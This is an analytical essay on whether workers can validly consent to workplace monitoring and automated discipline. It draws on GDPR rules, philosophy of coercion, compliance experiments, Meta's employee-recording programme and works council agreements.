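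Economic advantages are harder to assess. The depot could offer €50 a month to every packer who agrees to automated warnings. The EDPB allows some incentives. In one of its examples, a shopper who withdraws consent loses personalised discounts but still gets the general ones, which the EDPB does not count as a detriment. The depot could argue that a packer who refuses also only misses a bonus, but the EDPB's test for employees is stricter, since refusing must have no adverse consequences at all. A packer who earns €50 less than a colleague for the same work will probably see that as a penalty, especially if the depot paid for the bonus by freezing basic wages.

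It is uncertain whether section 26(2) still applies. The GDPR allows member states to adopt "more specific" rules on employees' data. On 30 March 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered such a rule from the German state of Hesse, in a case about school lessons streamed by video during the pandemic (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Live streaming by videoconference of classes in state school education*, 2023). The court held that a more specific rule must have content distinct from the GDPR's general rules (Agence Europe, *Court of Justice of EU clarifies notion of more specific rules*).

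Cardillo (2025) points out in *Entwurf eines neuen Beschäftigtendatengesetz* that the Hessian clause was almost identical to the first sentence of section 26(1). Accounts differ on what Germany's Federal Labour Court decided that May. Cardillo reports that the court no longer considered section 26 applicable without restriction, while the *Data Privacy Paper* from ILN, a network of law firms, reports that the court found the section inapplicable.

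Section 26(2) is more likely to remain valid than section 26(1) because it lists factors for judging consent that the GDPR does not mention, such as shared interests, whereas the Hessian clause mainly repeated the GDPR's own grounds for using data. activeMind.legal still presents section 26(2) as current law. Even if it no longer applies, a German court could consider the same factors when deciding whether a worker's consent was free under the GDPR.

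A government draft from October 2024 would replace this uncertainty with explicit conditions for voluntary consent at work. It was not yet in force in August 2026, according to *Employee Data Protection (Beschäftigtendatenschutz)*, a glossary entry by Leapsome, which sells human resources software.

### Platform workers

The Platform Work Directive restricts the use of consent more than German law does. According to its preamble, platforms should not rely on workers' consent to process their personal data, because workers often cannot refuse or withdraw consent without harming their relationship with the platform.

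The preamble is not binding, but some of the Directive's binding rules also give consent no role. Platforms may not use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, and the Directive makes no exception for a courier who agrees. A courier also cannot consent to having software close his account, because a human must make that decision.

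### Consenting to a decision by software

Explicit consent under Article 22(2)(c) of the GDPR must also be freely given. An employer that cannot rely on consent to monitor its packers can therefore hardly rely on it to let software discipline them, since a packer has more to lose when the software can issue a warning or dismiss him than when it only records his movements.

The right to withdraw consent also makes it hard for an employer to rely on consent for automated discipline. Suppose the software flags a consenting packer on Monday and will send the warning on Tuesday. On Monday evening he withdraws his consent and asks for a manager to decide. The flag was lawful when the software raised it, but sending an automated warning the next day would be a new use of his data, so the depot may not send it. Packers' consent is valid in the first place only if they can withdraw it without penalty,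 which means the depot can use the software to discipline only those who accept its decisions.

An employer could still design a valid scheme. The depot could let each packer choose between a manager and the software, with the same rules and penalties under either, and change his mind at any time. Some packers might choose the software, perhaps because they think the manager dislikes them. The depot would have to show that nobody's shifts or contract depended on the choice.

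The depot can use consent only if it keeps managers to review cases, so the scheme would save less of their time than it might hope. If packers who choose the software account for 300 of the 1,000 monthly flags, managers would still have to review the other 700. At 20 minutes per case, that would take about 233 hours a month, compared with 333 hours for all 1,000. The depot would also need someone to review the automated warnings that packers contest, because consent does not remove the right to human intervention after the decision.

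In the UK, explicit consent now matters mainly under Article 22B, for automated decisions that use special category data. The ICO has the same doubts about explicit consent in these cases as about consent as a lawful basis.

The depot's software takes into account that the packer with diabetes has longer breaks. If the depot asks him to agree to automated decisions that use his health data, he may worry that he will lose those breaks by refusing. His consent would be free only if he kept them either way and a manager decided his case if he refused. The depot could instead give his case to a manager from the start.

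### What the depot's form is worth

All the depot's workers signed a form agreeing to monitoring. If they signed it on their first day, on a separate sheet, and the depot offered no alternative, the form would fail almost every legal condition for consent to automated warnings.

| Condition | What the depot must show | What it has |
|---|---|---|
| Freely given | Packers could refuse at no cost | No alternative to signing |
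| Specific | Packers agreed to automated warnings | Agreement to monitoring only |
| Informed | Packers knew that software would decide and that they could withdraw | No mention of either |
| Unambiguous and explicit | Packers expressly agreed to automated warnings | An express statement about monitoring |
| Easy to withdraw | Withdrawing was as easy as signing | No procedure for withdrawing |
| Proof | Records of all the above | Signatures |

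A lawyer could easily fix most of these problems by drafting a form that describes the automated warnings and includes a box for withdrawing consent. But the form's wording cannot make the consent free, because that depends on what happens to a packer who does not sign.

If the depot is in the EU, it therefore has no valid consent for its automated warnings. If the warnings count as significant decisions and no other exception applies, the depot has been issuing them unlawfully and must either involve a manager meaningfully in each one or stop issuing them.

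Another lawful basis may still cover the monitoring itself. The EDPB does not let an organisation switch to legitimate interests retrospectively if the consent it relied on turns out to be invalid. The Greek authority also rejected such switches, but it gave PwC three months to make its data processing lawful instead of ordering it to stop. This suggests that an employer cannot justify its past monitoring with a new basis, but can start again on one that applies if it tells its workers about the change.

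The depot should not keep the old form as a backup, because that would repeat PwC's mistake of letting workers believe that the company relies on their consent. IAPP recommends asking employees to acknowledge company policies instead of consenting to them. A packer who signs to confirm receiving a monitoring notice gives up nothing and is not misled about his rights.

In the UK, the depot may be able to let software issue warnings without workers' consent. The consent form would then have no legal purpose, but it could still do harm, because a packer who remembers signing something may assume that he agreed to the warnings and cannot contest them. In the earlier example, 30 of the 100 wrongly warned workers objected successfully, so 70 undeserved warnings stood. If the form had kept ten of those 30 from objecting, 80 would have stood.

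## Does an employer's power make consent meaningless?

The regulators' doubts about workers' consent rest on an argument that would apply equally well in a country with no data protection law:

- Consent permits something only if the person could really have refused.
- A worker depends on the employer for income, and the employer controls pay, shifts and dismissal.
- A worker who is thinking of refusing cannot check that the employer will leave the refusal unpunished.
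- Consent at work is therefore rarely free.

Philosophers disagree about what makes refusal a real option, and economists and others dispute how much power employers have. The point about checking gets less attention, but employers may find it the hardest to answer.

### Threats, offers and poor options

Hardly anyone disputes that coercion invalidates consent. A patient coerced into a medical procedure, for example, has not validly consented to it. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what someone does. Employers seldom use force, so the question is whether "sign this or you can't work here" is a threat.

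In his 1987 book *Coercion*, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer separated threats from offers by comparing each proposal with a baseline. A person threatens someone by proposing to leave them worse off than the baseline if they refuse, and makes an offer by proposing to leave them better off than it if they accept. Suppose the depot introduces wrist trackers and tells both a job applicant and a packer who has worked there for six years that only people who wear one can work there. The applicant has no claim to a job, so the depot has made him an offer with a condition. The packer probably has a claim to keep his job, in which case the depot has threatened him.

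Much depends on the baseline, which could be what normally happens, what the person expects or what others owe him. *Notes to Coercion*, part of an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists Wertheimer and Joseph Raz among the philosophers who use a moral baseline, but adds that Wertheimer thought several baselines useful, depending on the question. A moral baseline makes the test partly circular here. To know whether the depot threatened the packer, we first have to know whether it may fairly make trackers a condition of keeping his job, so we can't use the test to decide whether the monitoring is fair.

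The applicant might also have no better offer. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argued that an autonomous person needs an adequate range of options as well as freedom from coercion. He imagined a man who has fallen into a pit and has enough food to survive, but whose only choices are ones like whether to eat now or later. Nobody is threatening him, yet he has almost no control over his life. An applicant for a packing job has far more choice, but if every warehouse in the area tracks its packers, he can't work as a warehouse packer there without being tracked.

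Raz was describing what a whole life needs to be autonomous, so it would stretch his view to conclude that every agreement made with poor options is void. Wertheimer, in his later work on exploitation, argued that people can validly consent to a deal that benefits them but is unfair. On that view, the applicant's signature counts as valid consent even if the depot is taking advantage of him. *Just Bargains*, a reply to Wertheimer, argues that respecting consent makes sense only if the person's options give her a reasonable prospect of advancing her interests. It also warns that such deals can reinforce the bad conditions that made them seem necessary. For example, each applicant who accepts a tracker makes tracking a little more normal, so later applicants may find fewer warehouses without it.

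Wertheimer seems right that the applicant agreed to something, since the applicant compared this job with his alternatives and took it. But his signature shows only that the job with a tracker was better than no job, which is very weak evidence that the tracking is fair.

### Who has the power, and who can check how they use it

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gave the best-known account of employers' power in her 2017 book *Private Government*. In a preface to *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on 'Private Government'*, published by the US think tank EPI, she restates her claim that US law makes employers dictators of their workplaces, with sweeping power that can extend to workers' lives off duty. She calls this government private because bosses rule "in ways that are largely unaccountable to those who are governed" (quoted in Maden, 2026).

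This accountability problem matters for consent because the employer who asks workers to agree also decides what happens to those who refuse. Patients are also in a weak position when a surgeon asks for their consent, but the surgeon doesn't set their wages.

Anderson's critics reply that workers can quit, and that even large firms have reason to treat staff well because they would otherwise have to pay more. Some add that employers could state their terms more clearly at the start, and others point out that gig workers choose their own hours. Quitting protects workers when other employers are hiring. But a packer who quits over a tracker loses his wages at once, while the depot loses only one of its many packers. He can make the depot reconsider only if many of his colleagues would leave too. Clearer terms would help him understand the tracker but wouldn't make it easier to refuse. A courier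 can log off whenever he likes, but the platform still controls which jobs he sees when he logs back on.

The critics have a better case outside the United States. In a *Times Higher Education* review of *Private Government*, Roscoe (2017) notes that Anderson's main target is the US, where labour laws are "flimsy". Most European employers need a reason to dismiss someone, so a packer there who declines a tracker has less cause to fear for his job. Employment law protects workers much less against small penalties, such as worse shifts.

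Suppose a packer refuses his employer's tracker in May and works four Saturdays in June instead of his usual two. A colleague may have been on holiday, or the manager may have been annoyed with him. He sees only his own rota, so he cannot tell. Even an employer that never punishes anyone would have trouble reassuring him, because he has to decide before he knows what will happen, and the employer's promise of no penalty is worth little if nobody can detect when it is broken.

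### Saying no is harder than it looks

People also agree to intrusive requests when they have little to fear. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019), Sommers and Bohns reported two experiments designed to study consent to police searches. In the first, a student experimenter asked 103 undergraduates to unlock their phones and let the experimenter take them out of the room "to check for some things". Of these students, 100 handed over their phones, 56 of them without hesitation. Another 100 students only imagined the request; 28% said they would hand over their phones and 14% said a reasonable person would.

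The students who faced the request also felt less free to refuse, rating their freedom at 3.3 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.1 among those who imagined it.

In the second experiment, the experimenter told some participants that they had the right to refuse and that refusing would not affect their payment or participation. Of those who heard this notice, 81% said they could refuse without penalty, compared with 30% of those who did not. But 83% handed over their unlocked phones, compared with 90% without the notice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The notice also did not make participants feel significantly freer. Sommers and Bohns think people find it hard to refuse mainly for social reasons, because refusing implies that the other person is untrustworthy or has asked for something improper.

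This weakens one common remedy for pressure at work, which is for the employer to announce, truthfully, that nobody will suffer for refusing. The announcement deals with the penalty but not with the awkwardness of saying no to the boss.

In the second experiment, 17 of the participants who handed over their phones thought a reasonable person would have refused, which suggests they complied unwillingly. High compliance alone does not prove that people were unwilling, since many of us agree to things we don't much mind.

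Later experiments found the same gap between prediction and behaviour. In *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, Sommers and Bohns (2024) asked people to let them read the browser histories on their phones. Only 27% of those who imagined the request expected to agree, but 92% of those who received it agreed. The gap also appeared with bag searches and in a more representative sample, and persisted when the researchers paid people for accurate predictions.

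Schlund, Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Giving people the words to say no*, told some participants that they could refuse and gave others words to use, such as "I'd rather not." In the larger of their two main experiments, with 323 participants, people with a script felt somewhat freer (4.8 against 4.5 on the same seven-point scale). Compliance was 78% with the script and 83% without it. The difference was not significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect on behaviour.

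### From the laboratory to the depot

In the phone experiments, no employer asked its own staff to accept monitoring, so the results cannot show what share of packers would sign a form against their wishes. Some differences between the experiments and a workplace would make that share higher than the results suggest, and others would make it lower.

Participants may have trusted a university not to harm them, and the episode lasted only a few minutes. A packer deciding about a tracker has more reason to object, because he would have to live with it for years. He may also have several days to think and colleagues to consult. In other research, Bohns found that people comply less with requests made by email or flyer than with requests made face to face, so packers could refuse more often if they filled in the form at home than if they signed it in front of their manager.

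On the other hand, the experimenters were students in ordinary clothes who had no say over anyone's income. HBR Arabic's *3 Ways to Make a Request That Doesn't Feel Coercive*, an advice article for managers, warns that simply asking for something can pressure people, particularly when the person asking has power over them. The packer will also see his manager again tomorrow.

Evidence from police stops suggests that people other than students also comply at high rates. Sommers and Bohns cite Los Angeles police data from six months in 2006, when 16,225 of 16,228 drivers agreed to a search. Online participants offered cash for a correct guess put the figure at about 65% on average. Ohio began requiring officers to tell drivers they were free to leave before asking to search, and the rate of consent did not fall. In interviews, many drivers said they had expected a search whatever they answered,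 and some who refused were searched anyway.

Drivers and packers have different things to fear, but both must judge a promise from someone with power over them. The Ohio drivers had at least some reason to doubt the promise they were given.

The finding most likely to apply at work is that outsiders underestimate the pressure to agree. A director who feels sure he would have refused the tracker and a judge who reads the signed form two years later are in the same position as the students who only imagined handing over their phones. This is a good reason not to rely on the director's or the judge's intuition about whether a packer felt free to refuse.

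### Pressure, ignorance and no way back

Consent can also fail because the worker did not understand what he agreed to, or because he cannot withdraw it later. These problems are easy to confuse with pressure, and an employer that fixes one may not fix the others.

In the early 2000s, Verizon New England required employees to carry company phones whose GPS could track them on and off company property. The employees formally consented, but later questioned whether they had understood how far the tracking went. OBHDP (2025), the newsletter of a journal on organisational behaviour, uses this example to introduce research by Schlund and Bohns, who found that people who ask for consent consistently overestimate how well informed the other person feels. In HRM Asia's *Employee consent goes beyond legal compliance*, Bohns suggests this happens because the person asking knows the material so well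 that their own explanation seems clear to them. She advises employers to give staff time to take in the information and ask questions.

That is sensible advice, though the research measured how informed people felt, which may differ from what they knew. A packer can feel fully informed after a friendly presentation that never mentioned the warnings, and he may not know there is anything to ask about. The Article 29 Working Party warned in 2017 that workers may not know monitoring technology exists, since software on a phone or laptop is much less visible than a camera.

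Giving workers better information does not remove the pressure on them to consent. A packer who will lose shifts if he refuses the tracker is not free to refuse, even if he understands exactly how it counts his idle minutes. A worker can also consent freely without being informed, as when a technician whom the depot could not replace happily signs a form she has misread.

The chance to withdraw matters most when people cannot know in advance how something will affect them. A packer might willingly accept a tracker and find after a month that he has stopped going to the toilet during shifts. Being able to hand it back would let him treat that month as a trial, instead of being bound by a decision he made before he knew the effects. Some uses of data make full withdrawal almost impossible. An employer can stop recording someone and delete the files, but if it has already trained an AI model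 on them, removing their influence on the model is much harder.

### What can be said for the signature

One objection is that a worker signs the employment contract under the same pressure as the monitoring form, often on the same morning. If his dependence on the employer makes the form worthless, it should make the contract worthless too, a conclusion nobody wants to accept.

The comparison is fair, but the law already limits what an employment contract can do, largely because of unequal bargaining power. A packer can agree to work for the depot, but in most countries he cannot agree to work for less than the minimum wage. One can treat consent to monitoring the same way: the packer agreed to work at the depot, but the depot still needs a justification for the tracker that doesn't depend on his signature. Declaring the whole contract void would hurt the packer it was supposed to protect,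 because he would lose his job. If only his consent to the tracker is disregarded, he loses nothing unless he wanted one.

Some packers might want one, so people may object that the argument treats adults as unable to decide for themselves. But someone can doubt an answer without doubting the competence of the person who gave it. Universities take this view of research on employees, without implying that employees are less intelligent than other volunteers. Kean University's *Research in the Workplace* warns researchers that employees may defer to an employer as an authority figure, which raises questions about their free choice even if the pressure exists only in their minds.

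However, the complaint is partly correct, because if an employer can never rely on consent, a packer who wants a tracker to prove how hard he works may have no way to get one. The remedy is to make refusal easy so that his consent is meaningful, instead of ignoring what he wants.

Employers' power also varies a lot. The depot may have dozens of applicants for each packing job but only one technician who can repair the sorting line. If she refuses a tracker, the director will probably give way. This is a good objection to any rule that consent at work is always invalid. It doesn't help an employer that gives everyone the same form, because the technician's freedom to refuse doesn't show that the packers are free to refuse too. Personal circumstances matter as well as skill. If the technician's visa depends on her job at the depot, she may be less able to refuse than a packer whose wife earns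 a good salary.

Finally, a choice can be valid even when the alternatives are poor. A patient who will die without an operation can validly consent to it. If desperation made consent void, surgeons could not help the people who most need them.

The surgeon did not cause the disease and cannot offer a painless alternative, whereas the depot wrote the rule that packers must wear trackers or leave, and could let them use a scanner without a tracker at little cost. An employer that chose to make workers leave if they refuse has weak grounds for citing their acceptance as consent. This reply is weaker where the employer cannot change the bad option. A security firm legally required to vet its guards is closer to the surgeon, and can truthfully say that it has no other job to offer someone who refuses.

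With these limits, the argument about power is sound for most requests employers make of ordinary workers, but it does not show that consent is impossible at work. The following cases differ mainly in how much a worker would lose by refusing.

### A fingerprint clock and an easy card

Suppose the depot lets packers clock in with a fingerprint or a card. A packer who chooses the card keeps the same job and pay, and the depot still records when he arrived. This is about as close as ordinary monitoring gets to the film crew example, in which the employer offered equivalent desks to people who did not want to appear on camera.

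The card has to be as easy to use in practice as the fingerprint clock. If the only card reader is at the far gate and using it adds five unpaid minutes to each shift, a packer who works 220 shifts a year loses more than 18 hours. The depot should also ask in a way that makes refusal comfortable, for example with a form that lists both methods with neither ticked in advance. If a supervisor stands at the enrolment desk telling each packer that he is free to choose the card, the phone experiments suggest that many will offer a finger anyway. If the two methods are equally good and packers choose in private, their consent to the fingerprint clock seems valid.

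### A paid wellness tracker

The depot might instead offer €20 a month to anyone who wears a wristband that measures steps, pulse and sleep. If everyone's normal pay stays the same, this counts as an offer under Wertheimer's test. Such a small payment is unlikely to overwhelm anyone's judgement, although €20 means more to a packer with rent arrears than to a director.

The main problem is that refusing can draw suspicion. If 280 of 300 packers wear the wristband, a manager may wonder what the other 20 are hiding, and one of them might have a heart condition or be in early pregnancy. Each colleague who accepts makes the remaining refusals more conspicuous, so the pressure to accept can grow even if nobody at the depot pushes for it.

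Consent could still be valid if an outside provider ran the scheme and the depot never learned who had joined or what the wristbands recorded. The depot would then have to pay the reward through the provider, since a line on the payslip would reveal who had joined. If managers can see individual results, the depot is paying for access to the health data of people whose contracts those managers renew, and their consent is much less convincing.

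### New terms before the next shift

Ten minutes before his evening shift, a courier opens his app and finds 14 pages of new terms, which let the company record his location between deliveries. The only button is marked "Accept", and he cannot work that evening unless he presses it.

The courier's consent has all three defects. He loses an evening's pay by refusing, has ten minutes to read the terms, and can withdraw only by giving up the work. The EDPB rejects consent in a milder case, in which users who refuse to share their location for advertising lose only the use of a photo-editing app.

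His tap still shows that the company displayed the terms, and that may be enough for a change that needs only notice, such as a new map. For his consent to the extra tracking to be meaningful, the company would have to let him keep working under the old terms while he decides, and afterwards if he says no. If it cannot run the service without the new data, it should explain why and rely on that need instead of on hurried consent.

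### Training the software that may replace you

In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that it was installing software on their work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots (Roytburg, 2026, in Fortune). The company wanted examples of how people use computers to train AI agents to do the same tasks. TechTarget reported that staff could not opt out, and that Meta promised not to use the data to evaluate their performance. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, wrote in a memo quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* that he expected agents would one day "primarily do the work", while people steered and checked them.

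Many employees objected. Some feared that the software would record passwords and immigration documents, and others feared that they were training their replacements. By early June over 1,500 had signed a petition, and Meta gave way a little by letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request for a permanent exemption.

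The programme stopped because of a leak. Washenko (2026) reported on 22 June, in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, that sensitive data had been visible to the whole company. Business Standard (2026) reported in September, in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, that the programme was still suspended, that the petition had passed 1,800 signatures, and that Meta would make participation optional if it brought the programme back. Meta had not said whether it had used the recordings to train any models.

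Meta did not ask for employees' consent at the start. The half-hour pause let an employee hide a password but not refuse the programme. An exemption does not give employees a right to refuse either, because the company may deny it.

The case also complicates the claim that sought-after specialists can say no. Meta's staff include some highly paid engineers, and RTÉ reported that several called the tool "dystopian" in internal messages. Their standing may have made it safer to complain, but it did not let any of them opt out individually.

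An optional programme would be better, but it would have a problem that the fingerprint clock does not. Suppose 100 people do the same job and 90 agree to the recording. The model can probably learn the job from those 90, so the ten who refuse keep their screens private but don't make their jobs any safer. They might as well accept, and since everyone else can reason the same way, all 100 could freely agree to something that most of them would vote against. Individual consent can protect an employee's passwords and private messages, but only a group decision can protect a shared interest such as job security.

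### Who refused, and what happened to them?

These cases suggest that a practical way to judge an employer's claim that its workers consented is to find out who refused and what happened to them. Say the depot asks 300 packers about the fingerprint clock and 60 choose the card. If the two groups have had similar shifts, warnings and contract renewals a year later, the 240 who gave a fingerprint probably had a real choice.

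Suppose the depot did not renew the contracts of 12 of the 60 card users (20%) and 24 of the other 240 (10%). A gap that large would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance, but it might have an innocent explanation. Perhaps temporary staff chose the card more often because they did not expect to stay. The depot would need to compare card users with other workers among its temporary staff before anyone could accuse it of retaliation.

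If nobody refused, there is nothing to compare. Everyone may have been happy to agree to something harmless, but unanimous agreement to anything intrusive should raise suspicion, since almost every driver whom the Los Angeles police asked also said yes. The depot should then check whether packers knew about the card, whether it worked, and who was in the room when they chose.

The comparison also has to include people who accepted and later changed their minds. If a depot treats early refusers well but questions everyone who hands back a tracker, it is easy to refuse at the start but harder to withdraw consent later.

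No packer can do this alone, because he sees only his own shifts and contract. The depot has all the records, but it is the party under suspicion. Packers will have good reason to believe the result only if someone who doesn't answer to the depot's managers can check the figures.

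## What can protect workers when individual consent cannot

The depot could probably keep much of its monitoring without its consent form. The GDPR offers employers other lawful bases, and the three that matter most at work apply when the data are necessary for a contract with the worker, for a legal obligation, or for the employer's legitimate interests. The depot needs its packers' hours to pay them, and the law requires it to report their wages to the tax office. Neither reason covers idle minutes, because the depot can pay a packer by the hour without knowing when he paused. It has to rely on legitimate interests to count the pauses.

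| Lawful basis | Example at the depot | How a packer can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Photo on the company website | Refuse, or withdraw later |
| Contract | Hours worked, to calculate pay | No right to object |
| Legal obligation | Wages reported to the tax office | No right to object |
| Legitimate interests | Idle minutes | Object, and the depot must stop unless it has compelling reasons |

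### The employer does the weighing

An employer that relies on legitimate interests to process workers' data must pass a three-step test. It must have a legitimate purpose, the data must be necessary for that purpose, and the workers' interests and rights must not override the employer's interests.

Running a warehouse efficiently is a legitimate purpose, but so broad that almost any data would seem to serve it. Suppose the depot names two narrower purposes, finding out why parcels leave late and dealing with packers who repeatedly stop work for no good reason. The total idle time on each packing line, without names, would be enough for the first purpose. The second requires names. But if weekly parcel counts identify the same people as a log of every five-minute gap, the log isn't necessary and the depot fails the test, as Serco did because fobs could have replaced its face scans.

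If the log is necessary, the depot still has to weigh its benefit against the packers' loss of privacy over things like toilet breaks and the 100 undeserved warnings they get between them each month. Safeguards count in the depot's favour. If the software ignored scanner faults, there would be 40 fewer undeserved warnings a month, and if the depot deleted the log after a month, managers could not use an old pause to justify a dismissal. The depot probably can't justify the log as things stand, but it probably could if it made both changes and had a manager hear each packer out.

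But the director does this weighing himself. Usually nobody outside the company has to approve his conclusion before the scanners are used, and a regulator may never look at it. Relying on legitimate interests instead of consent therefore takes power away from some workers. The packers lose little, because they could not safely refuse anyway. But the technician who repairs the sorting line could have turned down a tracker and kept her job, and now the depot doesn't have to ask her.

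The right to object, in Article 21 of the GDPR, restores some of this protection. A packer with a bowel condition could object to the log because of his situation. The depot would then have to show compelling reasons to go on counting his minutes, and he could have his data frozen while it decided whether it had them. However, he has to come forward alone, much as he would to refuse consent, and a packer who merely dislikes the tracking may have no particular situation to cite. An employer can also avoid objections by claiming that the contract requires the data, which gives it a reason to make that claim too broadly.

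Article 35 requires an impact assessment before an employer starts any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The depot would have to describe the monitoring, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and say how it will reduce the risks. If a high risk remains, the depot must consult the regulator before starting. Unlike an objection, the assessment comes early enough to change the system cheaply. But the depot writes the assessment itself, need not publish it, and has to seek the views of workers or their representatives only "where appropriate".

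### Bargaining as a group

Article 88 of the GDPR lets EU countries set more specific rules on employees' data, either by law or through collective agreements, including agreements between one employer and its works council. The rules must include safeguards for workers' dignity and rights, with particular attention to transparency, monitoring and data transfers within a group of companies.

Works councils are committees that a firm's employees elect. *Contested Transparency* (Burdin, Dughera and colleagues, 2023) lists Germany, Austria and the Netherlands as countries where an employer needs the council's approval for monitoring technology. In Germany, if the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. The council therefore has no absolute veto, but it can hold up a system until the employer bargains or the board rules.

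Works councils give workers a say over matters that no individual could negotiate. Many German works agreements ban the collection of individual performance data, according to Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace*. A 2021 reform also made employers pay for an expert to advise the council on AI. A council can therefore have someone test whether a fixed scale of idle minutes is fair, while a packer with the same doubt has nobody to ask. The reform also extended the council's right of co-determination to cases where AI is used in the guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss.

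The right has gaps, because German works councils have no general enforceable right to co-decide data protection matters, according to *No Enforceable Co-Determination Right in Data Protection Law* by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. The depot's council might be unable to force talks on how long the depot keeps the log, though it could ask for a short period as a condition of approving the scanners.

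Workers can also lose power even when a council has succeeded in limiting surveillance. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, 2024) describes a logistics company where managers had not set out to watch their staff, but workers still lost power because the system centralised knowledge of how the work was done. At the depot, packers who know which aisles jam on Mondays have some influence over how the work is organised. They have less once the software holds that information too, even if nobody ever looks at an individual score.

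Unions outside Germany also bargain over such systems. *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (2025), a working paper from the International Labour Organization, covers cases from five continents.

### The Workday case

In *MK v K GmbH* (2024), case C-65/23, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered whether a collective agreement can by itself make monitoring lawful. In 2017, a German company moved staff data to Workday, a new cloud system, on its parent company's server in the United States. The works council's agreement to a test phase listed the data the company could transfer, such as names, start dates and work phone numbers, and banned using the system to appraise workers during the test.

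The works council's chairman sued, claiming that the company had also transferred details that were not on the list, such as his private contact information, pay, tax number and marital status. He also argued that the company did not need real data, since it could have tested the software with invented records.

Germany's Federal Labour Court asked whether processing personal data under a collective agreement must meet the GDPR's general requirements, and whether judges should defer to the parties on what is necessary. On 19 December 2024 the Court of Justice answered that the general requirements always apply, and that judges must review necessity in full and disregard any provision that falls short. The Court of Justice accepted that employers and works councils usually know the workplace well, but it did not want them to weaken employees' protection through compromises made for economic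 or practical reasons.

This changed practice in Germany, where labour courts had largely allowed the two sides some flexibility, according to the law firm CMS's *European Court of Justice*. The chairman eventually received €200. He had narrowed his claim by then, so the German judges never examined whether the agreement itself complied with the GDPR, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Germany*.

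If the depot's works council accepts the five-minute log in return for two extra days of leave, a packer can still ask a judge whether the log is necessary, and the leave does not make it so. But Simmons & Simmons think the ruling makes such agreements much less attractive to employers, who can no longer use them to relax the rules. Employers may therefore bargain only where they have to.

### Does a collective agreement cure the defect?

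Collective representation solves much of the problem with individual consent. Representatives can refuse on workers' behalf, so no packer has to refuse in front of the manager who sets his shifts, and German law gives works council members special protection against dismissal. A group can also protect shared interests that individual refusals cannot, such as preventing recordings of everyone's work from being used to train software that would replace them. A works council can demand information about the whole workforce, so it could check whether people who declined a fingerprint clock later got worse shifts.

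Many workers have no such body, however. Under German law, employees have to elect a works council, and in most small firms they haven't. A courier who works through an app may never meet the colleagues he would need to organise.

A majority can also bargain away something that matters mainly to a few. Say 200 of 300 packers vote for the log in exchange for a later start in the morning. The 100 who vote against it include a pregnant packer and the man with the bowel condition, who will be logged as idle for far more minutes than the colleagues who outvoted them. They have not consented in any ordinary sense. The judge's power to review the agreement protects them, as do discrimination law and their own right to object. A union that wants judges to respect its deals may therefore underestimate how useful *MK v K GmbH* is to workers.

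The timing of consultation may matter most. For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 British call centre workers and interviewed union representatives at eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents worked under constant voice recording, which typically came with software that analyses the sentiment of each call. Representatives said the resulting scores could change variable pay by up to 40%. Employers often consulted workers only after deciding to adopt the software, so workers had little say over how it would affect pay or discipline.

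Consultation changes little once an employer has committed to a system. If a depot director signs a three-year software contract in March and meets the union in May, accepting a serious objection would mean paying for software he can't use. He can still offer minor changes, such as a different screen layout. Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to bargain collectively over whether to introduce a system and how to design it, rather than just notify workers shortly before installation.

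### An experiment in three German factories

Employers might accept earlier talks more readily if these did not reduce output. In the OECD working paper *Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez (2025) tested this with workers at three German manufacturing firms. The workers took part in a laboratory experiment that varied the design of a simulated algorithmic management system in ways that affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed the design and agreed on versions that they thought would preserve the firm's productivity gains and improve the job.

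An equivalent at the depot might let packers try two versions of the software, one that flags every five-minute gap and one that flags only long gaps and shows the packer why. Before the depot bought either version, the packers would learn what it was like to work under each, and the director would learn how many fewer parcels were packed with each.

The result is encouraging, but it shows only that managers and workers can reach a deal that is good for both sides where they already know how to negotiate one. Aloisi and De Stefano summarise the experiment as showing that consultation "preserved productivity gains while improving job quality", whereas Milanez reports this as the participants' judgement of the agreed design. Nobody's wages or job depended on the simulation, and the firms had works councils, so their managers were used to negotiating. Milanez calls for tests with more participants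 and in other sectors and countries.

Broader surveys in the OECD's *AI and work*, covering manufacturing and finance in seven countries, also found better outcomes where employers consulted workers. This may be partly because employers who treat staff well are also more likely to consult them.

### Rules that nobody can sign away

Some practices are harmful enough that lawmakers forbid them even if workers consent. The GDPR lets EU or national law provide that even explicit consent does not lift the ban on using special category data. The AI Act's ban on inferring workers' emotions also makes no exception for consent. If the depot bought headsets that infer from a packer's voice whether he is bored, the headsets would be illegal even if all 300 packers signed a consent form and the works council approved.

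In an older example from the United States, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars private employers, with some exceptions, from even asking workers to take a lie detector test. Workers cannot waive that protection by contract, except when they settle a legal case.

A ban spares workers from having to refuse a technology individually and risk suspicion for it. If no packer may wear the headset, a manager has no reason to wonder what a packer who declines it is hiding. A ban is also simpler to enforce, since an inspector only has to find the software, without having to work out who felt free to say no.

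But the protection a ban offers depends on how it defines the practice. The European Commission's guidelines read the emotion ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or face, so software that looks for angry words in a transcript falls outside it. Workers may be unable to tell which kind of software they face. Managers and developers assured the British call centre workers that the software analysed only the technical content of calls, but many of the representatives suspected that it also analysed tone.

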